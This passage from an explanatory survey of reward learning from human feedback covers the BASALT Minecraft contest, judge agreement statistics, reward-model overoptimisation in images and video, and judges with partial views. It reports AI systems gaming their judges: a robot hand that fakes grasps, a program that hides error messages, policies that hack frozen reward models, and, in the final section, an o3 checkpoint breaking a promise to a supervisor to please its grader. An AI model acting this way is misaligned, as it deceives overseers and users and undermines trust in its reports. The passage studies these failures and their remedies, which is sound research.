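where $v$ is its forward speed and $a$ lists the forces on its three joints, each between −1 and 1. The 1 is a reward for staying upright. An attempt lasts up to 1,000 steps but ends early if Hopper falls, so a Hopper that stands still the whole time earns about 1,000 points. The target score is 3,800, which means the robot can collect more than a quarter of it without a single hop.

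*The MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (Shah, Wild and colleagues, 2021) cites a 2018 experiment in which a learner that was meant to hop received the same positive reward whatever it did. Its training signal therefore contained no information about hopping. But falling ended the attempt and stopped the reward, so the learner stayed up and reached 1,000 points, about a third of an expert's score. Someone who saw only the score might have concluded that it had partly learned to hop. Scores in some Atari games can mislead in the same way. A player who doesn't play properly soon dies, so systems driven only by curiosity often score well.

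Christiano and colleagues avoided this problem by removing early endings from their tasks. Researchers can also report the score of a policy given no information about the goal, as in the zero-reward column above. Neither precaution helps if the reward omits something people care about, such as grace.

### BASALT, a contest judged by people

Shah and colleagues set up a contest, BASALT, to test methods on tasks that have no reward function at all. They chose Minecraft, a video game in which players explore a large world and build things out of blocks. Players pursue many different goals in it, so merely surviving reveals little about which goal the designer has in mind. Entrants received recordings of people doing four tasks, and the tasks themselves only in words:

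- **Find a cave.** The player has three minutes to get inside a cave, without digging down to make one.
- **Make a waterfall.** The player starts in the mountains with a bucket of water, and has five minutes to build a beautiful waterfall and take a scenic picture of it. The picture is whatever the player is looking at when it ends the game.
- **Build an animal pen.** The pen must stand next to a village house, have a gate and hold at least two animals of one kind. The player must not harm the village.
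- **Build a house.** The house must match the style of the village and stand in a suitable place. The player has 12 minutes, including a short tour of the result.

A program could check whether there is water on a mountainside, but not whether the view is scenic. Entrants could use almost any method, including hand-written rules, as long as their systems worked from the game's images and did not read object positions from the simulator.

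To compare two entries, the organisers ran both in the same Minecraft world and showed a judge the two videos. The judge picked the better attempt or called a draw. TrueSkill, a rating system for games, turned thousands of these judgements into ratings. Like the Elo system in chess, it raises the winner's rating and lowers the loser's. It also tracks how uncertain each rating is and adjusts the more uncertain ratings by more after each result.

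The organisers rescaled the ratings on each task and averaged them over the four tasks. If $x$ is an entry's rating on a task, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the average and standard deviation of all the ratings on that task, the score is

$$\frac{x-\mu}{\max(\sigma,\,1)}$$

The minimum of 1 stops tiny differences from deciding the contest. If every entry fails at house building and the ratings have a standard deviation of 0.1, an entry 0.1 above average scores 0.1. Without the minimum, it would score 1.

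#### The 2021 winners

*Retrospective on the 2021 MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (Shah, Wang and colleagues, 2022) describes the quite different methods used by the top three teams. KAIROS, the winner with an average of 0.67, trained one network on about 82,000 hand-labelled images to recognise things like caves, water and animals. A second network learned navigation from the recordings, and hand-written rules handled most of the remaining behaviour. Obsidian (0.61) only imitated the recordings, using a form of inverse reinforcement learning.

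NotYourRL (0.55) planned to train a reward model on human comparisons but ran out of time to collect any. The team generated comparisons with a program instead, assuming that human play is better than the system's play, the system's play is better than random play, and later clips are better than earlier ones. The reward model predicted these comparisons with over 80% accuracy on every task, but training on it brought no visible improvement, and the team submitted a policy trained by imitation. A reward model's accuracy on the kind of comparison it was trained on is therefore a poor substitute for watching what the policy does.

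The top teams learned from recordings and labelled images, and none used online human feedback, so the 2021 results show little about how well a system learns from judgements of its own attempts. Shah and colleagues also say that a second round of judging might have ranked the top three differently. KAIROS won because it scored 2.81 on the waterfall task. Its scores on the other tasks were roughly average, and it would have come fourth without the waterfall task.

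#### The 2022 winners and the gap to human players

In 2022, entrants could start from VPT, a large network that had learned from videos of people playing Minecraft and could already move around the world. Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback*, report the results. The organisers also had two expert players and a system that acted at random attempt the same tasks:

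| Player | Cave | Waterfall | Pen | House | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human expert 2 | 2.52 | 2.42 | 2.46 | 2.34 | 2.43 |
| Human expert 1 | 1.94 | 1.94 | 2.52 | 2.28 | 2.17 |
| GoUp (first place) | 0.31 | 1.21 | 0.28 | 1.11 | 0.73 |
| UniTeam (second) | 0.56 | −0.10 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.13 |
| voggite (third) | 0.21 | 0.43 | −0.20 | −0.18 | 0.06 |
| Simple imitation, supplied by the organisers | −0.43 | −0.23 | −0.19 | −0.42 | −0.32 |
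| KAIROS | −0.35 | −0.32 | −0.41 | −0.36 | −0.36 |
| Random actions | −1.80 | −1.29 | −1.14 | −1.16 | −1.35 |

GoUp scored a little over halfway between random play and human play on this scale. It used VPT to walk around, networks trained on hand-labelled images to spot caves, animals and flat ground, and hand-written sequences of actions to put up walls and doors. UniTeam's system searched the recordings for the situation most like its own and copied what the person had done next. The team voggite improved on simple imitation by giving more weight to rare but important actions, such as pouring the water.

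KAIROS switched to combining imitation with a reward model trained on comparisons people made during training. It won a research prize but scored slightly below the organisers' simple imitation method. This is weak evidence against training on judgements in general, because the competition limited each team to four days of computing and ten hours of human feedback for all four tasks. The result does show that hand-written rules can be quite effective even on tasks chosen because they are hard to capture in rules.

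The winning scores of 0.67 in 2021 and 0.73 in 2022 do not show progress, because each is relative to that year's entries. The judges also changed. A few contractors judged the 2021 entries and called a draw 80% of the time. In 2022, the judges were 65 online workers who had to pass a test on Minecraft and justify every choice in writing. Their draw rate ranged from 28% for caves to 44% for pens. The entries may have become easier to tell apart, or the new judges may have been more willing to pick a winner.

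#### The BEDD dataset

*BEDD* (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2023) turned the contest into a standing benchmark. The dataset has 13,928 videos of people doing the four tasks, totalling 361 hours and 26 million images, each paired with the player's action. It also has the 3,049 comparisons from 2022, which cover 17 players: 13 teams, the simple imitator, the random player and the two experts. Researchers can compare a new system with these players without paying for every comparison again. As of 2023, no system had matched the human players.

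The comparisons took 273 hours of work, or more than five minutes each, compared with three to five seconds for the short clips of 2017. In that time, the judges also answered several narrower questions about each pair. Their answers show that GoUp made waterfalls about as often as the experts did but chose worse places for them and took worse pictures, which a simple check for a waterfall would have missed. The random player also served as a test of the judges. It should do badly on every question except which player did the least harm, so a judge who rates it highly on any other question is probably not paying attention.

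### Rubrics for finished work

A rubric gives each attempt its own score, so researchers can compare results from different years. Examples include the 0-to-9 scale for peels and the five-level scale used for RoboReward's test set. The scores stay comparable only if judges keep applying the rubric the same way.

How much scorers are likely to disagree depends on what they have to judge. Luu and colleagues counted a drawer as open once the robot had pulled it past a fixed distance, and two people measuring that distance would rarely disagree. When scorers have to judge whether a peel is smooth or a house fits its village, at least two people should score some of the same attempts independently, and the researchers should report how often they agree. This is especially important when the scorer also supplied the training judgements, since a high score may then reflect one person's taste.

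The plain percentage of agreement can mislead. Suppose two judges each pass 90% of attempts. Even if they chose at random, they would agree on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of them. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. If the judges agree on 85% of attempts, $\kappa$ is 0.03/0.18, or about 0.17. A $\kappa$ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

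A small number of trials leaves the success rate uncertain even when judges agree perfectly. The robot arm that Luu and colleagues trained lifted a banana in eight of ten attempts with guessed answers and five of ten without. The 95% confidence intervals, the ranges of true success rates that fit these results reasonably well, are 49% to 94% and 24% to 76%. Splitting the 13 successes and 7 failures at random into two groups of ten would produce a difference of at least three successes about 35% of the time. With 100 attempts each and the same success rates, the intervals would be 71% to 87% and 40% to 60%, which do not overlap.

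Perfect results need the same caution. The peeling robot succeeded in all five of its attempts on apples, but that is consistent with a true success rate as low as 57%. For ten successes in ten attempts, the true rate could be as low as 72%, and for HIL-SERL's 100 out of 100, as low as 96%.

These intervals describe one trained policy, so they do not show whether a second training run, with new judgements, would produce an equally good one. In simulation, researchers can check this by repeating the training, as Luu and colleagues did five times for each dataset. On a physical robot, each repetition requires more hours of practice and more of the judge's time.

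## Where human judgement misleads training

Repeating a training run or adding test trials measures more precisely how well a policy meets its judges' standard, but does not show whether that standard was right. The judges may be unable to see something that matters, make mistakes, disagree with one another or prefer showy results. The reward model may also wrongly score behaviour that nobody has judged.

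### What the judge cannot see

In an example from OpenAI, people compared clips of a simulated robot hand to train it to grasp objects. The hand instead learned to hover between the camera and the object, so that it appeared to be grasping it. Learning this did not require a model of the people judging the clips. If the hand sometimes passed in front of the object by chance and people preferred those clips, training would have made the movement more common.

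Human judges also miss what a video doesn't show, such as the forces in a robot's joints. For this reason, when Christiano and colleagues measured the success of their simulated robots in 2017, they removed the standard rewards' penalty for large joint forces. This made the tests fairer, but the tests could not show whether the robots pushed harder than necessary. That matters little for the simulated robot Hopper, which under the Gymnasium formula loses only 0.003 points per step for running all three joints at full force and earns 1 point for staying upright. On a physical robot, however, excessive force can damage the motors or whatever the robot is holding.

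A judge can also see the whole result and still miss the problem. Suppose someone asks for an original drawing, and the system copies an existing picture with a few changes. The system needs only one picture to copy, but the judge would have to compare the drawing with every existing picture to be sure it is original. Even a judge who draws much better than the system could therefore be fooled.

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses training on judgements from a judge who sees only part of each attempt. Let $G$ be the true total reward of an attempt. The judge forms a belief about what happened and values the attempt at $G_{\text{obs}}$, the average of $G$ under that belief. A learning algorithm that assumes the judge sees everything will learn $G_{\text{obs}}$ instead of $G$.

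For a policy $\pi$, let $J$ be the average of $G$ and $J_{\text{obs}}$ the average of $G_{\text{obs}}$. Let $E^+$ be the average amount by which the judge overrates its attempts, counting zero for those the judge doesn't overrate, and let $E^-$ be the same for underrating. Then

$$J_{\text{obs}}(\pi) - J(\pi) = E^+(\pi) - E^-(\pi)$$

If the policy that looks best to the judge is not truly the best, and the truly best policy does not look best, then the first policy has a higher $J_{\text{obs}}$ and a lower $J$ than the second. The left side of the equation is therefore larger for the first policy, and so the right side must be too, which means that the judge overrates it more, underrates it less, or both. Lang and colleagues call the increase in overrating "deceptive inflation". They call the decrease in underrating "overjustification", because the policy gives up true reward to make a better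 impression.

They illustrate both with a program that installs software while the judge reads its log. If the judge is too trusting, the program learns to hide error messages. If the judge tends to assume that any step missing from the log was skipped, the program learns to print a long log, even though the judge would rather not read one. Similarly, a robot might waste time holding every object up to the camera.

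A simple calculation shows why human judgement can favour a fake grasp over a real attempt. Suppose a real grasp is worth 1 and anything else 0, and a hand that tries to grasp succeeds 60% of the time. Real and fake grasps look identical, and the judge believes that 80% of such pictures show a real one, so the judge values each picture at 0.8. Trying to grasp then appears to be worth 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48, while faking every time appears to be worth 0.8. If a more suspicious judge believes that only 10% of the grasps are real, the values fall to 0.06 and 0.1, so faking still scores higher.

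The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons by a single judge with a fixed goal, whose choices follow the Bradley-Terry model. It also assumes that the same behaviour always looks the same to the judge. Real judges are less consistent, and Lang and colleagues expect the problems in practice to be at least as bad. But the theorem compares only the best policies by each measure, so it doesn't show how much true reward is lost or how soon in training the problem appears.

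### Giving the judge a better view

OpenAI dealt with the false grasp by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge. A second camera might also have worked, since a false grasp is obvious from the side.

Extra views of an object help only if the evaluator considers them together. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes the "Janus problem", in which 3D generators produce objects with several front faces. The scoring model rates flat images of the object, and each side looks fine by itself.

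Extra viewing time helps when the evidence is on screen but easy to miss. Christiano and colleagues found that longer Atari clips were often easier to compare because they gave more context. But from the original camera angle, a judge could not have told whether the hand touched the object, however long they watched.

Tools can give the judge information that isn't visible in the video or drawing. A display could show the joint forces beside each clip, although a designer who can measure those forces could instead keep the written penalty and leave the rest to the judge. For the drawing, an image search might find the original. The system could also show which pictures it consulted, but this is harder if its network memorised the original during training. Training the system to point out similarities creates a conflict, because a useful explanation will sometimes lower the drawing's rating.

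If the view can't be improved, the learning algorithm can take the judge's ignorance into account. Lang and colleagues tried this with a simulated judge in four versions of the software task. The ordinary method failed in all four, and the adjusted one found the best policy in three, once by luck according to the researchers. In the fourth, the judge's answers didn't contain enough information. The same can happen with the grasp. Let $r$ and $f$ be the values of real and fake grasps. An algorithm that knows the judge's beliefs can work out that

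$$0.8r + 0.2f = 0.8$$

The true values, $r=1$ and $f=0$, satisfy this, but so do $r=0.5$ and $f=2$, which make faking the better policy. In practice, nobody knows a judge's beliefs this precisely. Lang and colleagues also mention the option of combining many judgements from a partial view, which are easy to collect, with a few from a full view, which are harder to collect.

### When the policy leaves the judged behaviour behind

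Even a judge who sees everything rates only a small part of what a policy does. The endless volleys in Pong arose when all the judgements came from the start of training. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) found in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* that a reward model can fail in this way even if it comes from a successful training run.

Their system combined comparisons with demonstrations by an expert game tester, who played between three and nine episodes of each of nine games. Training had three stages:

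1. The policy learned to imitate the demonstrations.
2. A judge compared 1.7-second clips of this policy, and a reward model learned from the answers. In some runs, it also learned from automatic comparisons, in which a clip of the expert always beat a clip of the policy.
3. The policy practised for 50 million steps on the predicted reward, while the judge kept comparing new clips. The judge made between about 1,100 and 6,800 comparisons in total.

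A program that knew the game score answered most of the questions. With about 1,000 comparisons, the system beat imitation alone in seven of the nine games, and it played Pong and Enduro better than people do. Demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of performance. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where rewards are rare, comparisons without demonstrations brought no progress. In Private Eye, comparisons made the policy worse than imitation alone unless the automatic comparisons were included. In Enduro, the demonstrations made performance worse because the expert had played rather badly.

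The researchers then froze reward models from successful runs and trained new policies on them from scratch. None of the new policies did significantly better than those trained with online feedback. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, they did much worse, and their game score collapsed while their predicted reward rose.

Part of the trouble was that the predicted rewards matched the true ones well over long stretches of play, but less well from one second to the next. If a reward model starts to reward the player just before it picks up a key, for example, a policy can hover next to the key and keep collecting reward. With online feedback, a judge will soon see clips of the hovering and reject them. Even with online feedback, scores sometimes dropped while the predicted reward rose, but only temporarily. Ibarz and colleagues found persistent reward hacking only when the reward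 model was frozen.

### The curve of over-optimisation

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) is the classic study of how quality changes as a language model policy optimises an imperfect reward. According to *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), the researchers replaced human judges with a fixed "gold" reward model so that they could measure true quality throughout. They trained a second reward model on the gold model's preferences, then trained the policy on the second model's rewards.

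Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence between the trained policy and the original. The gold score, measured from its starting level, followed

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are positive constants that depend on the reward model's size and training data. The slope is $\alpha - \beta - \beta\ln d$, so quality peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$. It is back where it began at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta}$, which is always about 2.7 times as far. With $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.5$, the two points are 2.7 and 7.4. The score that the policy was trained on kept rising past the peak, so it gave no warning.

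*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the same curve fits methods like DPO, which train on comparisons without a separate reward model. Leaving out the reward model therefore doesn't prevent overoptimization, at least for language models.

### Over-optimised pictures and videos

Image generators show the same rise and fall. *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards* (2026) tracked PickScore without training on it. The score at first rose with the training reward, then stalled or fell. By then the generator was adding people nobody had asked for and drifting towards an anime style.

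In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) trained an image generator on HPS, a reward model that predicts human preferences. Its pictures became oversaturated and less faithful to the prompt. With every reward they tried, they also found distorted objects, such as bent tennis rackets and duplicated limbs. They then assembled 202 pairs of pictures, each with one sound picture and one with a visible fault. HPS scored the sound picture higher in 108 pairs, which is close to chance, and a model that predicts beauty did so in only 84. Still, training on HPS raised realism on a separate benchmark from 0.36 to 0.45, so the average picture improved even though HPS barely distinguished sound pictures from faulty ones.

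Collecting more judgements helps but doesn't remove the problem. In *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model on about five million votes by users of Arena, a website where people compare pictures without knowing which generator made them. When they tuned the generator FLUX.2 on this reward alone, the reward kept rising, but quality soon levelled off and then declined. Even at its best, the tuned version beat the original in only 51% of comparisons judged by Gemini 3.5 Flash and 42% of those judged by GPT-5.4. For another generator, Ideogram 4, the figures were 27% and 29%. The votes reflected general appeal but contained little information about whether a picture included everything in the prompt.

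In videos, a common casualty is movement. Su, Han and colleagues (2026), in *CoRe*, trained a video generator on a frozen reward model and measured the results with automatic scores:

| Training steps | Reward | Movement | Image quality | Consistency of the subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.64 | 68.1 | 67.9 | 96.4 |
| 500 | 0.67 | 54.2 | 67.1 | 97.0 |
| 1,000 | 0.74 | 27.8 | 64.2 | 97.6 |

A subject that hardly moves is easy to keep consistent. *Video Generation Models* (2026) reports that existing rewards favour sharp, stable clips and so discourage movement. Training can also cause too much movement when the prompt describes an action. In an example from *EasyTune* (2026), a model was supposed to animate a person lifting their right foot and setting it down, but after too much training, the person kept lifting the foot.

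People can often see what these reward models miss. In *Motion-Aware Reward Modeling for Instruction-Guided Video Editing* (2026), tuning a video-editing model with a reward model reduced movement by 61%, while a score for matching the text improved. The researchers also showed people videos with suppressed or faked movement. The reward model's score for motion quality agreed with the human majority in only 23% of these trials, far worse than chance. A reward model that also received the changes between frames agreed in 87%, and including it in training kept movement near its original level. In this case the human judgements were good enough, and the problem was what the first reward model had learned.

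Training can amplify small errors in the scores. Under Flow-GRPO's relative scoring, for example, rewards of 0.500, 0.501, 0.502 and 0.503 have the same effect as 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, so the generator may learn from meaningless differences.

### Keeping the reward accurate

Online feedback is the most direct remedy, because judges see the policy's newest errors. Su and colleagues automated a version of it that refits the reward model ten times for every generator update, without anyone judging the new videos. Their system treats good real videos as better than both generated videos and poor real ones. After 600 updates, the movement score had risen to 86.7, but image quality had still fallen to 64.4. The method's ranking would also become wrong if the generated videos surpassed the real ones.

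A penalty for drifting from the starting model keeps the policy where the reward model is more reliable. It doesn't correct the reward model, and if it is too strong, it also blocks real improvements. In Su and colleagues' experiments, an extra loss that tied the generator to real videos had a similar effect. The videos took hundreds of steps to decline, whereas without the loss they blurred after about 15 steps and collapsed by step 100. *EasyTune* also recommends stopping training early, when validation results stop improving. This requires a measure of quality other than the reward.

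Ensembles work when the reward models make different mistakes. Suppose three of them score a familiar picture 2, 2 and 2, and an unfamiliar one 5, 1 and 0. The averages are equal, but the disagreement shows that the second is unreliable, and a more cautious method could use the lowest score instead of the average. Ensembles fail if all the models miss the same faults. When Hong and colleagues combined HPS with an object detector, training became steadier but the distorted objects remained. They then wrote an automatic check for such faults, using about 200 example pictures. It ranked the picture without faults higher in 161 of the 202 pairs. Adding it to HPS raised realism from 0.45 to 0.58 but lowered the score for beauty from 0.61 to 0.55.

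Ban and colleagues added checklists of what each prompt asked for, which a vision-language model applied to every picture. When they examined 205 failures of the resulting generator, they found garbled text that nobody had requested and photographs in place of drawings. They wrote a detector for each and used it as a veto. If $z$ is the preference reward, and $v$ is 1 when a detector finds a fault and 0 otherwise, the new reward is

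$$\bar z = z - v\max(z, 0)$$

If a picture is faulty, a reward of 1.5 is reduced to 0, while a reward of −0.7 stays the same. Passing the check adds no reward, so the generator can't collect reward just by satisfying the detector. When the researchers rewarded pictures for passing instead, the win rate against the original fell from 63% to 53%.

The vetoes didn't raise the overall win rate, which was 64% without them, but the versions with and without vetoes failed on different prompts. Averaging their weights gave a win rate of 66%. In blind human votes on Arena, the averaged model scored 69 points above the original, which corresponds to winning about 60% of the time. People still had to find the two exploits before anyone could write the detectors, and a generator may learn others.

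### Judges who make mistakes or disagree

Ibarz and colleagues also had contractors judge the clips, and found mistakes in 5% to 10% of their answers. This figure doesn't distinguish between mistakes caused by tiredness, confusion or a slip of the hand. When the researchers added errors to a scripted judge's answers at these rates, performance fell little in most games but sharply in Montezuma's Revenge. Rare rewards probably explain the difference. If only 2% of 6,800 comparisons involve a reward, just 136 pairs are informative, while a 10% error rate produces 680 wrong answers, most of them about clips with no reward.

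Random mistakes are fairly easy to reduce. If three judges each err 10% of the time, independently, their majority is wrong only 2.8% of the time, though this takes three times as much work. A majority vote can't correct a mistake that the judges share, such as rewarding the wrong kind of progress. In Pong and Breakout, the contractors cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the policy learned to sometimes drop the ball to get an easy hit on the restart. In Montezuma's Revenge, they punished deaths, which the game's score doesn't, and the policy became passive. The contractors had been told to judge only the outcome visible in each clip.

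With pictures, two judges can disagree without either being wrong. The trained judges of ImageReward chose the same picture only about 65% of the time. A single reward model for everyone learns how often each kind of picture wins, and training can then turn a modest majority into near-uniformity. Suppose 60% of judges always prefer vivid pictures and 40% always prefer muted ones. The Bradley-Terry model gives vivid pictures an advantage of $\ln(0.6/0.4)$, or 0.41. If the original generator makes both kinds equally often, the best generator under a KL penalty of strength $\beta$ makes them in the ratio

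$$\frac{p_{\text{vivid}}}{p_{\text{muted}}} = e^{0.41/\beta}$$

With $\beta = 1$, 60% of the pictures are vivid, matching their share of the votes. With $\beta = 0.1$, 98% are vivid, so two users in five almost never get what they like.

Averaging can also favour a compromise that few people like best. Suppose 40% of judges rank vivid pictures first, moderate ones second and muted ones last, another 40% rank them in the opposite order, and 20% put moderate ones first. Moderate pictures beat each of the others in 60% of comparisons, so they get the highest reward, although 80% of judges prefer another kind. Learning each user's taste separately avoids both problems, but it needs enough judgements from each user.

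The same arithmetic can turn a slight preference into showy pictures. If people choose the brighter of two pictures 55% of the time and $\beta$ is 0.05, the generator makes the brighter kind 98% of the time, so it is hard to tell how much of the showiness comes from people's taste and how much from training. When Ban and colleagues trained on preference alone, the pictures drifted towards generic embellishment. Only model judges compared that version with the original, so people might have liked it. Checklists help here too, because someone who asked for a plain white background can see that a lavish one is wrong, however attractive it is.

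### Whether training teaches a system to please its judge

A policy can exploit a judge's mistakes without any representation of the judge, as the robot hand did. A more capable system might learn to predict what its judge wants and do that, even when it can predict that its users want something else. This is hard to detect, because a system that aims to satisfy its judge behaves the same as one that aims to serve its users whenever the judge rewards what users want.

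Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested for it by changing what a model believes. They used versions of o3, a language model from OpenAI, saved at four points of a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. For each test, they took these steps:

1. They trained one copy of the model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and style guides, which stated that the program grading its work preferred one thing and OpenAI's leadership the opposite.
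2. They trained a second copy on documents in which the preferences were the other way round.
3. They gave both copies the same tasks and measured how much more often each behaviour occurred when the grader was said to prefer it.

The documents described only what each party preferred, and never showed a model acting on it. If $p_1$ is the rate of a behaviour when the grader supposedly favours it and $p_2$ the rate when the leadership does, the gap is

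$$\Delta = \ln\frac{p_1}{1-p_1} - \ln\frac{p_2}{1-p_2}$$

In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could finish its work only by using it. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time when the grader supposedly rewarded finishing the task, and 9% when the grader supposedly rewarded honesty. An early version broke it 40% and 24% of the time. The gap in log-odds grew from 0.7 to 4.2.

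Other tests used harmless coding style choices, such as single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 sets of tasks, the models increasingly followed the grader's preferences as training went on. When the documents set users against the leadership and left out the grader, the gap changed comparatively little. This suggests that the models weren't simply becoming more responsive to any authority. The method also gave mostly correct answers for models deliberately trained to please a particular party. But the shift towards the grader was clear in only two of the four main sets of tasks, and all the evidence for it comes from a single training run of one model family. Training on invented documents may also have changed the models in unintended ways.

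The result applies only indirectly to robots and image generators. The grader was a program that scored code rather than a person watching clips. Hopper's policy receives joint positions and speeds, so it cannot learn from a document what its judge prefers. The false grasp and the motionless videos can be explained without assuming that a model learned its judge's preferences this way, and better views or a corrected reward model can deal with them.

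The concern is more relevant to robot policies built on vision-language models, which have learned from large amounts of text and might form a representation of the people or programs that rate them. Højmark and colleagues' method could in principle test such a robot. For example, researchers could train one copy on accounts saying that raters reward speed and another on accounts saying that they reward neatness, with the owner wanting the other quality in each case. If each copy folded shirts the way its raters supposedly prefer instead of the way the owner wants, a high rating would be weaker evidence of how the robot folds when nobody is rating it.
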